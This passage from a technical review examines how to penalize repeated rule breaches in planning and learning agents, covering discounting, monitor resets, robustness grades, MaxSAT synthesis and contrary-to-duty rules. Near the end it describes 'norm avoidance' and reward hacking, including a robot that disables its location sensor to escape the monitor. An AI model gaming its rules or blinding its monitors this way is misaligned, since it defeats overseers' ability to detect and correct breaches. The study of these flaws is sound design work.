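In the last test, the robot leaves glass on the floor forever because discounting limits the total cost to 100. Without discounting, the cost would grow by 1 at every step, so in any run with more than 196 further steps, the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass and accept the damage. Raising the discount factor slightly, to γ = 0.995, also reverses the decision. A permanently dirty room then costs 200 and the interruption 3.98, so warning the person and leaving the glass costs 203.98, compared with 200 for vacuuming.

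Discounting has this effect because it makes later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99, delaying a penalty of 200 by one step reduces it by 2, while leaving the room dirty for another step adds a penalty of only 1. Once the person knows about the glass, waiting is better than vacuuming at each step, so the robot never vacuums.

With the same γ, the penalty for a step in breach halves if the step comes 69 steps later and falls to about a tenth if it comes 230 steps later. The total penalty for an endless breach can never exceed 100 times the weight, and the first 100 steps account for 63 per cent of that. In this sense a discounted charge per step also saturates. The penalty for one more step in breach never reaches zero, but it shrinks over time, even if the agent has committed no earlier breach.

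Discounting doesn't always make late breaches more tempting. If the hospital robot gains 5 from crossing the ward and is penalized 6, discounting both by the same factor leaves a net loss on every trip. But discounting distorts comparisons between different times. It rewards an agent for postponing an unavoidable breach, and it makes the penalty for a lasting breach of one rule seem small relative to the penalty for a brief breach of another.

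Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the total penalty for an infinite run finite, but they say it is debatable whether future violations should count as less wrong. One alternative they discuss, a fixed time horizon, would be similarly short-sighted because the agent would ignore everything beyond it. Under the other, a long-run average, a violation that eventually ends would not count at all. They suggest that a hybrid might work but do not propose one. Reyes Castro and colleagues can add up violation time without discounting because their routes always end.

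### Moving the monitor back after a breach

Neufeld and colleagues move the monitor after each breach, so in the merchant experiment the penalty still applied to the second dangerous area. They also consider it undesirable to keep punishing an agent that has stopped breaking the rule. Where the monitor should move next depends on which of the three kinds of duty they distinguish was breached.

A *punctual* duty applies at a single moment, such as unloading when bandits attack. After a breach, the monitor returns to its starting position.

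A *maintenance* duty begins with a trigger and lasts until a deadline. A hospital robot, for example, might have to keep a door closed from the moment a fire alarm sounds until the all-clear. If the robot opens the door, the monitor returns to its previous position, in which the duty is in force, and adds another charge for each further step that the door stays open. If the monitor returned to its starting position instead, the robot could leave the door open without further charge until a new alarm sounded. Neufeld and colleagues compare this return to the previous position with the norm suspension used by Kasenberg and Scheutz.

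An *achievement* duty requires the agent to do something at least once before a deadline, such as a merchant reaching the market before sunset. After a missed deadline, the monitor returns to its starting state and waits for the next trigger. If it stepped back to the pending state instead, the merchant would be penalized again at every step of the night. The reset avoids this, but it also means that a missed deadline is penalized only once, so a merchant who is already late gains nothing under this rule by arriving an hour after sunset instead of never.

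Resetting also lets a designer excuse the first breach and charge for the rest. In one test, Neufeld and colleagues banned taking wood from trees, with a penalty of 100, and added a reward of 100 for taking wood while carrying none. The reward cancels the penalty for the first piece, but a second piece incurs the full penalty if the merchant still has the first. The trained merchant took wood exactly once, so it responded to a penalty that starts with the second breach, the reverse of a one-off charge.

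A monitor that resets after each breach charges for every step of a violation rather than once per episode. When a rule forbids the robot from being in a ward, the monitor registers a breach, returns to its starting position, and registers another breach at the next step if the robot is still there. To charge once per visit, the monitor needs a third position, "in breach", which it enters with a charge at the first bad state and leaves only when the rule's condition is true again. For rules about momentary events, such as eating a ghost in Pac-Man, charging by step and charging by episode give the same total.

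### Lateness and false observations

*Online Motion Planning with Soft Metric Interval Temporal Logic* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2021) gives a missed deadline a penalty that grows with the delay. Metric interval temporal logic adds time limits to temporal logic, so it can express "reach the pear within 10 seconds". In an ordinary monitor for this rule, the verdict at 10 seconds is final. Li and colleagues add transitions out of the violation states, including one for when the agent reaches the pear late. The agent is penalized for the time between the deadline and its arrival. Only hard constraints, such as avoiding obstacles, keep a violation state with no exit.

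The cost of each movement is its duration multiplied by

The penalty is (1 − α) × (number of missed deadlines) + α × (1 if the agent is breaking any soft rule that has no time limit, otherwise 0).

In a simulated Pac-Man maze, the soft rules were to stay off the grass and to eat fruit within set times. With α = 0.8, each second on the grass adds a penalty of 0.8 and each second of lateness adds 0.2, so Pac-Man should accept up to four seconds of delay to avoid one second on the grass. When an obstacle made it impossible to follow both rules, Pac-Man went around the grass and ate the pear late.

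Under this formula, the penalty grows as a violation continues, but not when the agent breaks more untimed rules at the same time. Missed deadlines add up, but the last term is 1 whether the agent is breaking one untimed rule or five. If Pac-Man also had a soft rule against making noise, it could make noise while on the grass without any further penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) develops a version for learners that do not know the probabilities in their environment. At each step, the agent chooses both an action and what the monitor reads. The penalty is the number of facts the agent changed in that reading, so a true observation incurs none. In the paper's example, a robot should keep visiting two places, a and b, but obstacles surround b, so no policy can satisfy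 the task. In the relaxed version, the robot can keep visiting a and incur a penalty of 1 each time it has the monitor read "at b". The paper proves that the relaxed version always contains some pattern of behaviour that the monitor accepts.

For "always clean", a dirty truck would report itself clean at every dirty step and incur a penalty of 1 each time. The monitor would never enter Vio. If the rule were "always clean and quiet", a dirty and noisy truck would incur a penalty of 2. The penalty roughly measures how badly the truck breaks the rule, but it depends on how the designer describes the world. Replacing the fact "clean" with "clean wheels" and "clean doors" could double the penalty for the same mud. Cai and colleagues also discount future violations, so their learner has the same incentive to delay.

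### Entries, time, or both

A designer who wants to penalize later violations must still choose what to count. Suppose the hospital robot receives a penalty of either 20 each time it enters the ward or 4 for each minute it spends there.

| Behaviour | 20 per entry | 4 per minute | Both charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit of 5 minutes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One visit of 30 minutes | 20 | 120 | 140 |
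| Six visits of 5 minutes | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Thirty visits of 1 minute | 600 | 120 | 720 |

Within a single visit, a charge per entry works like a one-off charge, because staying adds no further penalty. A robot that has entered the ward by accident has no reason to leave, and if it expects to come back, it has a reason to stay, because a second entry would add another penalty of 20.

A charge per minute gives the robot a reason to leave as soon as it can, but one 30-minute visit incurs the same penalty as 30 one-minute visits. This suits harm that builds up with time, such as motor noise, but not harm that comes with each arrival, such as waking patients by opening the door. The robot can also halve its penalty for a crossing by driving through the ward twice as fast, which may be worse for the patients.

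The two charges can be combined, as Reyes Castro and colleagues did with their separate rules for crossing the line and for driving on the wrong side. The ratio between the charges determines when the agent should interrupt a breach. If the hospital robot has two jobs in the ward with a gap between them, leaving and coming back adds 20 for the new entry but saves 4 per minute outside. Ignoring any charge for travel, it should leave if it can stay out for more than 5 minutes. For the simulated car, two extra crossings would have added 20, so returning to its own lane would have been worthwhile only if it could stay there for more than 20 units of time, and the gap between the obstacles allowed about 17.

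A faulty sensor can inflate a count of episodes. If it flickers while the robot stands at the ward door, it may record dozens of entries but only a few seconds inside. A count of time steps depends instead on the length of a step. Halving the step doubles the charge for the same visit unless the designer also halves the weight, and it also changes the effect of γ. Multiplying by the actual duration, as Reyes Castro and colleagues and Li and colleagues do, avoids the doubling.

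A charge per step also loses its effect when the agent cannot end the violation, for example because the ward door has locked behind the robot.

Neither count reflects how serious a breach is at any moment. In the planning example, a state with v = 1 adds as much to the penalty as a state with v = 4. If two cars pass a parked vehicle at the same speed, one with a gap of 90 centimetres and the other with a gap of 5, both break Singapore's one-metre advice for the same length of time and receive the same penalty.

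## Ranking degrees of violation

If an agent runs forever, a penalty for every step in violation can add up to infinity. Discounting keeps the total finite, but only by shrinking the penalties for later violations. Another approach, instead of adding up penalties, ranks behaviour by whether the agent never violates the constraint, eventually stops violating it, or keeps violating it forever.

### Four grades for an always constraint

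*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2018) applies this idea to reactive synthesis, in which a program builds a controller from temporal logic formulas. The controller is a finite-state machine that runs forever and must satisfy the hard formulas whatever its environment does. If no controller can also satisfy all the soft constraints, the program looks for the one that comes closest.

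For a soft constraint □p, the grades are as follows, with ◇ as another way of writing F ("eventually").

| Grade | Strongest formula satisfied | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always satisfied | □p | There is no breach |
| Violated only finitely often | ◇□p | From some point on, there are no more breaches |
| Satisfied infinitely often | □◇p | Breaches may go on forever, but p keeps becoming true again |
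| None of these | none | From some point on, p may be false forever |

A controller earns a grade only if every run it can produce satisfies the formula, so the grade describes the worst case.

Dimitrova and colleagues give the example of a museum robot that must keep visiting a special exhibition and should never enter the staff office. The key to the exhibition is in the office, so the robot has to enter it at least once. If only the first violation were penalized, a robot that fetches the key once would score the same as one that returns to the office on every tour. Their ranking grades the first robot "violated only finitely often" and the second "satisfied infinitely often", which is lower, so a robot that has already entered the office can still lose a grade if it keeps returning.

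### Combining several constraints

When there are several constraints, the program counts how many reach each grade or better. It compares controllers first by the number of constraints satisfied infinitely often, then by the number violated at most finitely many times, and last by the number always satisfied. This order is lexicographic, so a later count matters only if the earlier ones are equal.

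*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019), an extended version of the work, illustrates the order with a restaurant robot. Two tables can each request service, and the robot should always serve a request at the next step, but it can't be at both tables at once. Suppose both tables make a request at every step. If the robot alternates, it satisfies both constraints infinitely often and neither from some point on, which gives (2, 0, 0). If it always serves table 1, that table's constraint reaches every grade and table 2's reaches none, which gives (1, 1, 1). Alternating ranks higher because its first number is larger.

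Reversing the order of the three counts reverses the choice. Always serving table 1 still gives (1, 1, 1), but alternating now gives (0, 0, 2), which is worse. The original order favors spreading the violations between the tables, while the reversed order favors keeping as many constraints as possible intact, even if that means abandoning the rest. Dimitrova and colleagues leave the choice of order to the application.

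### Turning the search into a MaxSAT problem

The program sets a maximum number of controller states, b, and looks for the best controller within that limit. It writes the search as a MaxSAT problem, a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables. Some conditions are hard, meaning they must hold. The others have weights, and a standard solver looks for the assignment that satisfies the greatest total weight.

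For n soft constraints, each constraint adds three weighted conditions:

- weight n² if the controller satisfies it infinitely often
- weight n if the controller violates it only finitely often
- weight 1 if the controller always satisfies it.

A constraint that meets the conditions for one grade also meets those for every worse grade, so a constraint that always holds earns n² + n + 1. With two tables, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Alternating between the tables scores 4 + 4 = 8, and always serving table 1 scores 7. Swapping the weights 4 and 1 reverses the order, because alternating then scores 2 and always serving table 1 still scores 7.

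To test whether breaches eventually stop, the program changes the constraint's monitor so that every arrow that led into the violation state leads back to the start instead. This is similar to the resets that Neufeld and colleagues use. The program then tries to assign each reachable combination of controller state and monitor position a number from 0 to b that never falls along any run and rises at every breach. If the controller could keep breaching the constraint forever, no such numbering exists, because the number would eventually have to exceed b. If the starting combination can be numbered b, the number can't rise, so the controller never breaches the constraint. A separate numbering tests whether p keeps becoming true again.

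### Sizes and times

In the museum experiment, the robot must repeatedly lead visitors from the entrance to Exhibition 1, then Exhibition 2, then back. It needs the office key before it can enter Exhibition 2. It can travel between the exhibitions through either a library or a narrow passage. The soft constraints are to avoid the office, the library, and the passage when it is occupied.

The power-network experiments have supplies that can fail and loads that need electricity. Critical loads must always have power, and the soft constraints are that the other loads always have power too. Some instances also discourage frequent switching between supplies.

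| Problem | Soft constraints | Controller states allowed | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 3 | 6 | No valid controller | 3.7 s |
| Museum | 3 | 8 | 25 of 39 | 2,856 s |
| Museum | 3 | 10 | 30 of 39 | Over 2 hours |
| Three loads, one needing power only at the start | 2 | 2 | 11 of 14 | 0.12 s |
| Three loads, one needing power only at the start | 2 | 4 | 13 of 14 | 0.26 s |
| Eight loads, switching discouraged | 23 | 4 | 12,503 of 12,719 | 4.8 s |
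| Eight loads, switching discouraged | 23 | 6 | No result | Over 2 hours |

The times exclude the translation of formulas into automata, which took up to 200 seconds. These problems are small, and adding two states can make the solver exceed its time limit. In the 2019 version, the ten-state museum problem timed out, with a limit of one hour instead of two.

The grades work as intended in the small power network. When two supplies are working, one ordinary load may have to go without power while the third load starts up. The weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a score of 13 means one load always has power and the other lacks it only finitely often. A controller with only two states scores 11, which means the second load may lose power again and again.

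A score close to the maximum can be misleading. In the largest network, the score is 12,503 out of 12,719, yet the controller may keep violating nine of the 23 constraints forever. The weights are 529, 23 and 1, so a constraint satisfied only infinitely often loses just 24 points, and nine such constraints account for the missing 216.

The museum scores seem inconsistent with the published formulas. With eight states, the robot enters the office once, never enters the library and always takes the passage. With ten, it alternates between the passage and the library, which Dimitrova and colleagues describe as optimal. The weights are 9, 3 and 1, so the eight-state score of 25 must be 13 for the library, 12 for the office and 0 for the passage. But the published constraint on the passage also holds whenever the robot is outside the exhibitions, such as at the entrance. The robot returns there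 on every tour, so it satisfies the constraint infinitely often and should earn 9 more points. Its total would then be 34, more than the 30 for alternating. The program may have used slightly different formulas from those in the paper.

An agent can easily get the grade "satisfied infinitely often" if its breaches are brief. A robot that walks through the library on every tour still gets this grade, because it is outside the library most of the time. To distinguish it from a robot that enters the library only on alternate tours, a designer would need a formula that applies to whole tours instead of single steps.

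### Robust linear temporal logic

The grades come from earlier work on robustness. *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (Tabuada and Neider, 2015) builds them into the logic itself by giving every formula one of five values instead of true or false. For □p, the top two values are the two best grades above. The other three, in descending order, are for runs in which p is both true and false infinitely often, true only finitely often, and never true.

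*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) writes the four ways of violating □p as 0111, 0011, 0001 and 0000. The digits show, in order, whether the run satisfies □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p. A museum robot that enters the office once and leaves therefore gets 0111 for "never in the office".

Tabuada and Neider designed the logic for rules of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system must keep its guarantee". In ordinary temporal logic, such a rule stops constraining the system as soon as the assumption fails. Take the hospital robot that should stay out of the ward, and suppose its rule is

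□(the detour is open) ⇒ □(the robot is outside the ward).

If a spill blocks the detour once, the left side is false and the whole formula is true, even if the robot then crosses the ward on every later trip. As under a one-off charge, crossings after the first breach make no difference, but here that breach is somebody else's.

In robust temporal logic, the formula is fully true only if the guarantee's value is at least as good as the assumption's. If the detour is blocked only finitely many times, the robot may enter the ward only finitely many times. A robot that keeps entering it forever gets a lower value.

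The designer supplies only the formula. By contrast, Tabuada and Neider describe an approach by Bloem and others that compares how often the system and the environment break their rules, which requires the designer to define functions that count errors. The extra values make the automaton larger. For a formula with k subformulas, the worst-case size grows with 5ᵏ instead of 2ᵏ. When k = 10, that is a factor of about 9.8 million instead of 1,024.

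*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes the violation of the guarantee as "always proportional" to the violation of the assumption. The grades of violation are proportional, but the number of violations need not be. If the detour is blocked once and the robot crosses the ward a thousand times before it stops, the assumption and the guarantee both have the value 0111, so the formula is fully true.

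The logic also doesn't distinguish one violated assumption from several. If the designer joins two constraints with "and", an agent that has broken one finitely often can break the other finitely often without lowering the value further. Dimitrova and colleagues avoid this by adding the grades.

Tabuada and Neider derive the five values by asking how many times p is true and how many times it is false, and by separating only the cases that ordinary temporal logic can tell apart. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) reaches the same five by replacing "always" with successively weaker operators. But temporal logic can also express "at most three breaches", so a finer scale is possible.

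### Long-run averages

The grade "satisfied infinitely often" covers both a robot that enters the office on every tour and one that enters it on every hundredth. A long-run average separates them. It is the limit of

(breaches in the first N steps) / N

as N grows.

*Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) studies controllers for systems under attack, such as a remotely controlled drone. An adversary sees the controller's policy and tampers with its commands. When the controller cannot satisfy both its task and a constraint that must always hold, it first maximises the probability of completing the task. It then minimises the expected average rate at which it violates the constraint, assuming the worst attack. The abstract describes this as minimising the expected number of violations, which is a different goal from minimising their rate.

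Niu and Clark also introduce the average cost per cycle, where a cycle is one round of a repeated task. Suppose a museum tour takes ten steps and the robot enters the office once per tour, a rate of 0.1 entries per step or 1 per tour. If the robot waits at the entrance for ten extra steps on each tour, the rate per step halves to 0.05 but the rate per tour is still 1, so measuring by cycle removes a reward for waiting.

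*Mean-payoff* synthesis optimises a long-run average of numbers assigned to each step. Dimitrova and colleagues name a method by Tomita and others as the closest to their own. That method turns each soft constraint into such an average and maximises a weighted sum of the averages. Dimitrova and colleagues object that the sum doesn't show how far the controller satisfies each constraint. For example, if the restaurant robot gets requests at every step and the weights are equal, always serving table 1 gives averages of 1 and 0, while alternating gives ½ and ½. The sums are equal, so the method ranks the two behaviours equally.

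### One breach and a thousand

Now suppose the hospital robot makes deliveries forever, and a spill forces it through the ward on the first trip.

| Behaviour | Grade | Average crossings per trip | Total at 20 per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses on the first trip only | Violated only finitely often | 0 | 20 |
| Crosses on the first 1,000 trips | Violated only finitely often | 0 | 20,000 |
| Crosses on every third trip | Satisfied infinitely often | 0.33 | Unlimited |
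| Crosses on every trip | Satisfied infinitely often | 1 | Unlimited |

Unlike a one-off penalty, the grades and the average give the robot a reason to stop crossing eventually. But neither distinguishes one crossing from a thousand. Any finite number of crossings divided by N tends to zero as N grows, so after the forced crossing, one more again adds no penalty. The undiscounted total has the opposite weakness, since it distinguishes the first two rows but not the last two.

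Each grade works like a one-off penalty for breaking a weaker formula. In *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, Rahmani and O'Kane (2020) use a method without grades to plan for a robot that entertains the residents of a retirement home. The user lists n soft formulas in order of importance, and breaking the i-th adds a penalty of nⁿ⁻ⁱ, however badly the robot breaks it. If a user listed □p, ◇□p and □◇p separately, the penalties would be 9, 3 and 1. The total penalty would be 9 for finitely many breaches, 12 for endless breaches with recoveries, and 13 for permanent failure. One more breach adds to the penalty only if it moves the run into a worse grade, and a single breach never changes whether the number of breaches is finite.

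This is a serious weakness for an agent that makes a new plan after every trip, because it can always cross the ward once more and plan to stop later, without lowering its grade. It could do this forever. A controller fixed in advance does not have this problem, because the synthesis program has already checked all its future behaviour.

Dimitrova and colleagues prove that if a controller with b states violates a constraint only finitely often, no run contains more than b of the breaches that the redirected monitor registers. The eight-state museum robot could therefore make at most eight such visits to the office if it eventually stopped making them. However, its score would be the same for two visits as for one.

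The grades distinguish even fewer cases on finite runs, where ◇□p and □◇p both require only that p hold in the last state. If the hospital robot has six deliveries to make and finishes outside the ward, it earns the same grade whether it crosses the ward once or six times.

### Counting within a grade

A designer can close the gap by counting breaches within the grade "violated only finitely often". One way uses an option that Dimitrova and colleagues already provide. The user can supply a list of weaker versions of each constraint, provided that each version follows from the one before. "At most one breach" is an ordinary temporal logic formula,

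□(¬p ⇒ ○□p),

where ○ means "from the next state on". It requires that p hold forever after any breach. "At most two breaches" is

□(¬p ⇒ ○□(¬p ⇒ ○□p)),

and the pattern continues. If the list runs □p, at most one breach, at most two, and so on up to k, followed by ◇□p and □◇p, every breach up to k + 1 lowers the grade. After that, the marginal penalty is zero until the breaches become endless. A longer list also makes the search harder. Each formula needs its own automaton, and with three constraints and ten versions of each, the largest weight is 3⁹ = 19,683.

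The numbering in the MaxSAT problem could do this with less computation, although Dimitrova and colleagues do not use it this way. The starting combination can have the number b − j exactly when no run contains more than j registered breaches. The program could therefore add a small reward for each unit the starting number is above zero. For three constraints and eight states, this would add 21 conditions of weight 1. Multiplying the old weights by 22 would ensure that a reduction in breaches never outweighs a better grade. The program would then favor an eight-state museum robot that enters the office once over one that enters twice.

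When breaches go on forever, every total is infinite, so controllers can be ranked by their rate of breaches per cycle instead. A designer could compare controllers first by grade, then by the number of breaches if it is finite and by the rate if it is not. The hospital robot would then rank the four behaviours in the table in the order shown, from best to worst.

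## Adding duties that apply after a breach

Counting or grading breaches can give an agent a reason to stop, but neither specifies how it should behave during a breach or make up for one. *Contrary-to-duty obligations* do this by stating what an agent ought to do once it has broken another rule. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, ought to place an order next. The constraint "the cabinet is always full" is violated as soon as something is missing, and it doesn't include a duty to order more.

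### Gentle murder

Contrary-to-duty obligations come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. One of its classic puzzles, which J. W. Forrester published in 1984, has two rules:

- You ought not to kill.
- If you kill, you ought to kill gently.

The rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" both seem reasonable, but in the standard early system of deontic logic they lead to a contradiction if someone is going to kill. By the second rule, he ought to kill gently. In that system, if you ought to do A, and doing A always involves doing B, then you ought to do B. Killing gently involves killing, so he ought to kill, which the first rule forbids.

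Later logics block this inference in various ways. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) allows obligations only about single facts, not compound statements. "Kill gently" would then be a single fact, so a duty to kill gently would not imply a duty to kill. The logic also lets an act be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction.

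### Joining both rules in one formula

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined whether temporal logic can express such pairs. Suppose the hospital robot has a primary rule to stay out of the ward and a secondary rule to drive quietly if it is in the ward:

□(outside the ward) ∧ □(in the ward ⇒ quiet)

The joined formula is true of exactly the same runs as the primary rule alone. A run that satisfies the left half never enters the ward, so it satisfies the right half automatically. If the robot does enter the ward, the whole formula fails, however quietly it drives, so the secondary rule can't guide what it does there. Neufeld and colleagues prove this equivalence for any such pair, provided that no other rule conflicts with it.

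They also tried a looser standard, *weak compliance*. A run complies weakly if, whenever it violates a primary rule, it obeys the secondary rule that goes with it. Under this standard it is the primary rule that has no effect, because a robot that is always quiet in the ward complies whether it goes there once, on every trip or never.

Both problems appeared in an early version of the merchant game with its two pacifist rules. The joined formula prevented the merchant from leaving home. Under weak compliance, the merchant's best route led through both dangerous areas. A different system produced the intended behaviour. At each step, it used a theorem prover to filter the merchant's actions and choose a "lesser evil" if none complied. But running a prover while the agent acts is slow, and the agent cannot plan ahead to avoid situations in which every action is bad.

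### A separate penalty for each rule

Two years later, Neufeld and colleagues presented a version of the restraining bolt in which each rule has its own monitor and penalty. Breaking the secondary rule therefore adds to the total penalty even when the agent has already broken the primary one. They took the approach from the logician A. R. Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose neglect brings a sanction.

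Let the penalty be a for entering the ward and b for making noise there. The marginal penalty for a crossing then depends on what the robot has already done.

| Charging rule | First crossing, quiet | First crossing, noisy | Later crossing, quiet | Later crossing, noisy for the first time | Later crossing, noisy again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined formula, w charged once | w | w | 0 | 0 | 0 |
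| Separate rules, each charged once | a | a + b | 0 | b | 0 |
| Separate rules, charged at every breach | a | a + b | a | a + b | a + b |

Suppose a noisy crossing takes 3 minutes, a quiet one takes 5, and the detour takes 8. A spill forces the robot through the ward on the first of its six trips, and every penalty is 20. The totals are as follows.

| Behaviour | Joined formula, charged once | Secondary rule only, charged once | Separate rules, each charged once | Separate rules, charged at every breach |
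|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses quietly once, then takes the detour | 65 | 45 | 65 | 65 |
| Crosses quietly on all six trips | 50 | 30 | 50 | 150 |
| Crosses noisily on all six trips | 38 | 38 | 58 | 258 |

With the joined formula, the robot does best by crossing noisily every time. Separating the rules makes it quiet, but it still crosses on all six trips because the primary penalty applies only to the first crossing. It goes back to the detour only when each breach adds a penalty. A designer who wants the robot to stop crossing, and to be quiet if it does cross, therefore needs both separate and repeated penalties.

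Neufeld and colleagues tested such a pair in their Pac-Man experiments. They added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still for a turn after eating a ghost to the rule against eating ghosts and the higher-priority rule to eat one early on. With no rules in force, the DQN player failed to pause an average of 3.43 times per game. When trained with all three rules, it averaged 0.0 failures to pause and 0.86 ghosts eaten per game. The monitors reset after each breach, so this result supports repeated penalties for both rules, not one-off ones.

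If an agent rarely breaks the primary rule, testers can seldom see whether it would obey the secondary one. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* gets around this by forcing the agent to make the wrong move, then checking whether the secondary obligation held from the resulting state. The same test would work for the planners and learners whose later breaches nobody has counted.

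### Repairs, compensations and new norm instances

Quiet driving limits the harm during a breach, but other secondary duties require the agent to undo the harm afterwards. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, give the example of litter on a plaza. A norm against littering applies from the moment an agent enters the plaza until it leaves. If the agent drops rubbish, the violation activates a second norm, which requires it to pick the rubbish up within a set number of time steps. It has to pay a fine only if it misses that deadline.

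Like one-off penalties, logics built on Anderson's idea did not distinguish repeated violations. According to Mellema and Dignum, the earlier ones treated a state as either in violation or not. A later system labelled each violation with the norm concerned, which was enough for contrary-to-duty rules but could not represent two violations of the same norm. Another, designed for deadlines, could not handle a recurring duty, such as paying rent. Mellema and Dignum therefore label each violation with the norm, the agent and the time. An agent that drops three wrappers at different times has three recorded violations, and each can have its own repair and fine.

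They also describe an earlier planner that used linear temporal logic. A violated norm could not become active again in that logic, so the planner's designers had it create a new copy of the norm, called a *norm instance*, after each violation. The planner accepts a plan that violates norms only if the plan repairs every violation. This works much like resetting a monitor, except that the agent must repair each further breach instead of losing points. It suits norms against littering better than norms against noise, since no later action can restore a patient's lost sleep.

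A rule can also name a compensation, in the form "do A, or failing that, B". Governatori and colleagues' logic of norms has an operator for this. The rule can have more than two steps, for example "stay out of the ward; failing that, cross quietly; failing that, tell a nurse". Neufeld and colleagues discuss a legal case of this kind, where weak compliance gives the right verdict because someone who provides the compensation has done what the law requires. They reject weak compliance for the gentle murderer, who has still done something he ought not to have done.

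### Violation counts weighted by norm

Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a positive whole number as its weight, and the agent makes the decision with the lowest total weight of violated norms. They point out that, whatever the weights, breaking both rules of a contrary-to-duty pair has a higher total than breaking only the primary one. If entering the ward has weight 6 and noise has weight 1, the total for a robot that has to cross is 7 if it crosses noisily and 6 if it crosses quietly.

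This guarantee holds because their total counts only violations. The hospital robot also counts its travel time, and driving quietly takes 2 minutes longer. With the same weights, the noisy crossing totals 10 (3 for travel time and 7 for violations) and the quiet one totals 11 (5 and 6), so the robot crosses noisily. For an agent with a task of its own, the secondary penalty has to be larger than the amount that obeying the secondary rule adds to the rest of the total.

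The weighted total also covers a single decision and counts each norm at most once. An agent that solved a new problem of this kind at every step would incur the norm's weight again at each step where it was in breach. If it chose a whole day's route as one decision, with one norm for the whole day, the penalty would apply only once.

Unlike the other designs, their logic addresses the problem that an agent may not know it has broken the primary rule. A norm's condition can refer to what the agent believes. In their example, a self-driving car must not move right to let an emergency vehicle pass if it cannot rule out a cyclist there. The robot's secondary rule could similarly require it to drive quietly if it cannot rule out that it is in the ward.

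Neufeld and colleagues use a weighted count for another purpose, to choose the penalties. They tried 100 settings of the penalties for each set of rules and scored the resulting players. Each norm adds a term to the score that equals 1 if there are no violations and falls in equal steps to 0 at the largest possible number. In one set of rules, the term for eating a ghost early had weight 100 and the term for not eating the orange ghost had weight 10. Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice in a game, so each time, including the second, lowers the score by 5. Every secondary duty adds another penalty to find. They searched for penalties because the earlier method, which computed them exactly, had needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms.

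### Saturation and unforeseen harm

A secondary rule fails in the same way as the primary rule if it is also charged only once. Suppose the robot's first delivery is so urgent that it has to cross the ward at full speed. With each rule charged once at 20, its total is 83 if it then takes the detour, 68 if it then crosses quietly and 58 if it crosses noisily every time. It has already incurred both penalties, so it chooses the noisy crossings. A third rule for noisy robots, such as keeping their lights off, would fail in the same way once broken. If both monitors are reset, the totals become 83, 168 and 258, so the robot takes the detour.

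Resetting doesn't help with harm that no rule mentions. If the robot knocks over a drip stand while crossing quietly, the primary penalty gives it a reason not to come back, but neither rule gives it a reason to call for help. The 2022 paper partly addresses this by stating duties in general terms and listing separately what counts as an instance of each term. For the merchant, handing over goods in a dangerous area counts as negotiating. The robot's secondary rule could likewise forbid disturbing patients, with noise, bright lights and blocked doors all counting as disturbance, but someone would still have to think of adding knocked-over drip stands to the list. A program then checks every combination of the facts that can label a state to find which states break the rules. The merchant's world has 29 such facts, which gives more than 500 million combinations, although most could never occur.

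Rules with conditions also give an agent a reason to control the conditions. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) calls it *norm avoidance* when agents learn to game their norms, and compares this to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. In some of his test cases, agents can bring about the circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. A hospital robot might learn to switch off its location sensor before crossing, if the monitor relied on that sensor to detect the ward.

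### When the secondary duty becomes a fee

A rule about killing gently, Neufeld and colleagues write, "should not give us license to murder". The risk is greatest when the secondary duty is easy to fulfil. Let c be the cost of obeying it. Once the robot is in the ward, it can either obey at cost c or disobey and incur b, and it will choose whichever is cheaper. The full price of a crossing is therefore

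a + min(b, c).

Here c is 2 minutes. If the designer sets the primary penalty a to 0, a quiet crossing takes 5 minutes and the detour 8. The ban on entering the ward then only slows the crossing by 2 minutes, so the robot enters on every trip. Raising b from 20 to 20,000 changes nothing, because a quiet robot never incurs b. The planner that insists on repairs has the same weakness if it attaches no other penalty to a breach. A truck that saves 10 minutes on a muddy road and needs 4 minutes for a wash will take the muddy road every time.

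In Pac-Man, fulfilling the secondary duty lowers the score even less. The player loses 1 point for standing still for a turn and gains 200 for eating a ghost. If the duty to pause had replaced the ban on eating ghosts, the player could have eaten all four and paused after each. It probably ate so few because there was a separate penalty for eating them.

The main reply to this objection is to keep the primary penalty in force for every breach. In the hospital, the detour is then better than a quiet crossing as long as a exceeds 3. But for any finite a, the robot will still cross if the detour is long enough, as it could be during building work even with a = 6. A designer who finds that unacceptable can give the primary rule strict priority over travel time, as Reyes Castro and colleagues did. Neufeld and colleagues moved away from strict priorities because breaches can occur by accident.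 A self-driving car whose first priority is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk of one. They instead let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight loss on a more important one, even if the latter is the most important norm of all.

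## Choosing how the penalty grows with the number of breaches

A monitor that resets lets a designer penalize every breach, but the penalties do not have to be equal. The total penalty after n breaches, P(n), can grow by a constant, decreasing or increasing amount with each breach. The choice matters most when the total is capped, because a larger penalty for the first breach then leaves less for later ones.

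### Conditions on the schedule

Suppose an agent has N chances to breach a constraint and knows what it would gain from each, in the same units as the penalty. List the gains from the largest, g₁, to the smallest. An agent that breaches n times does best to use the n most profitable chances, so it complies fully if

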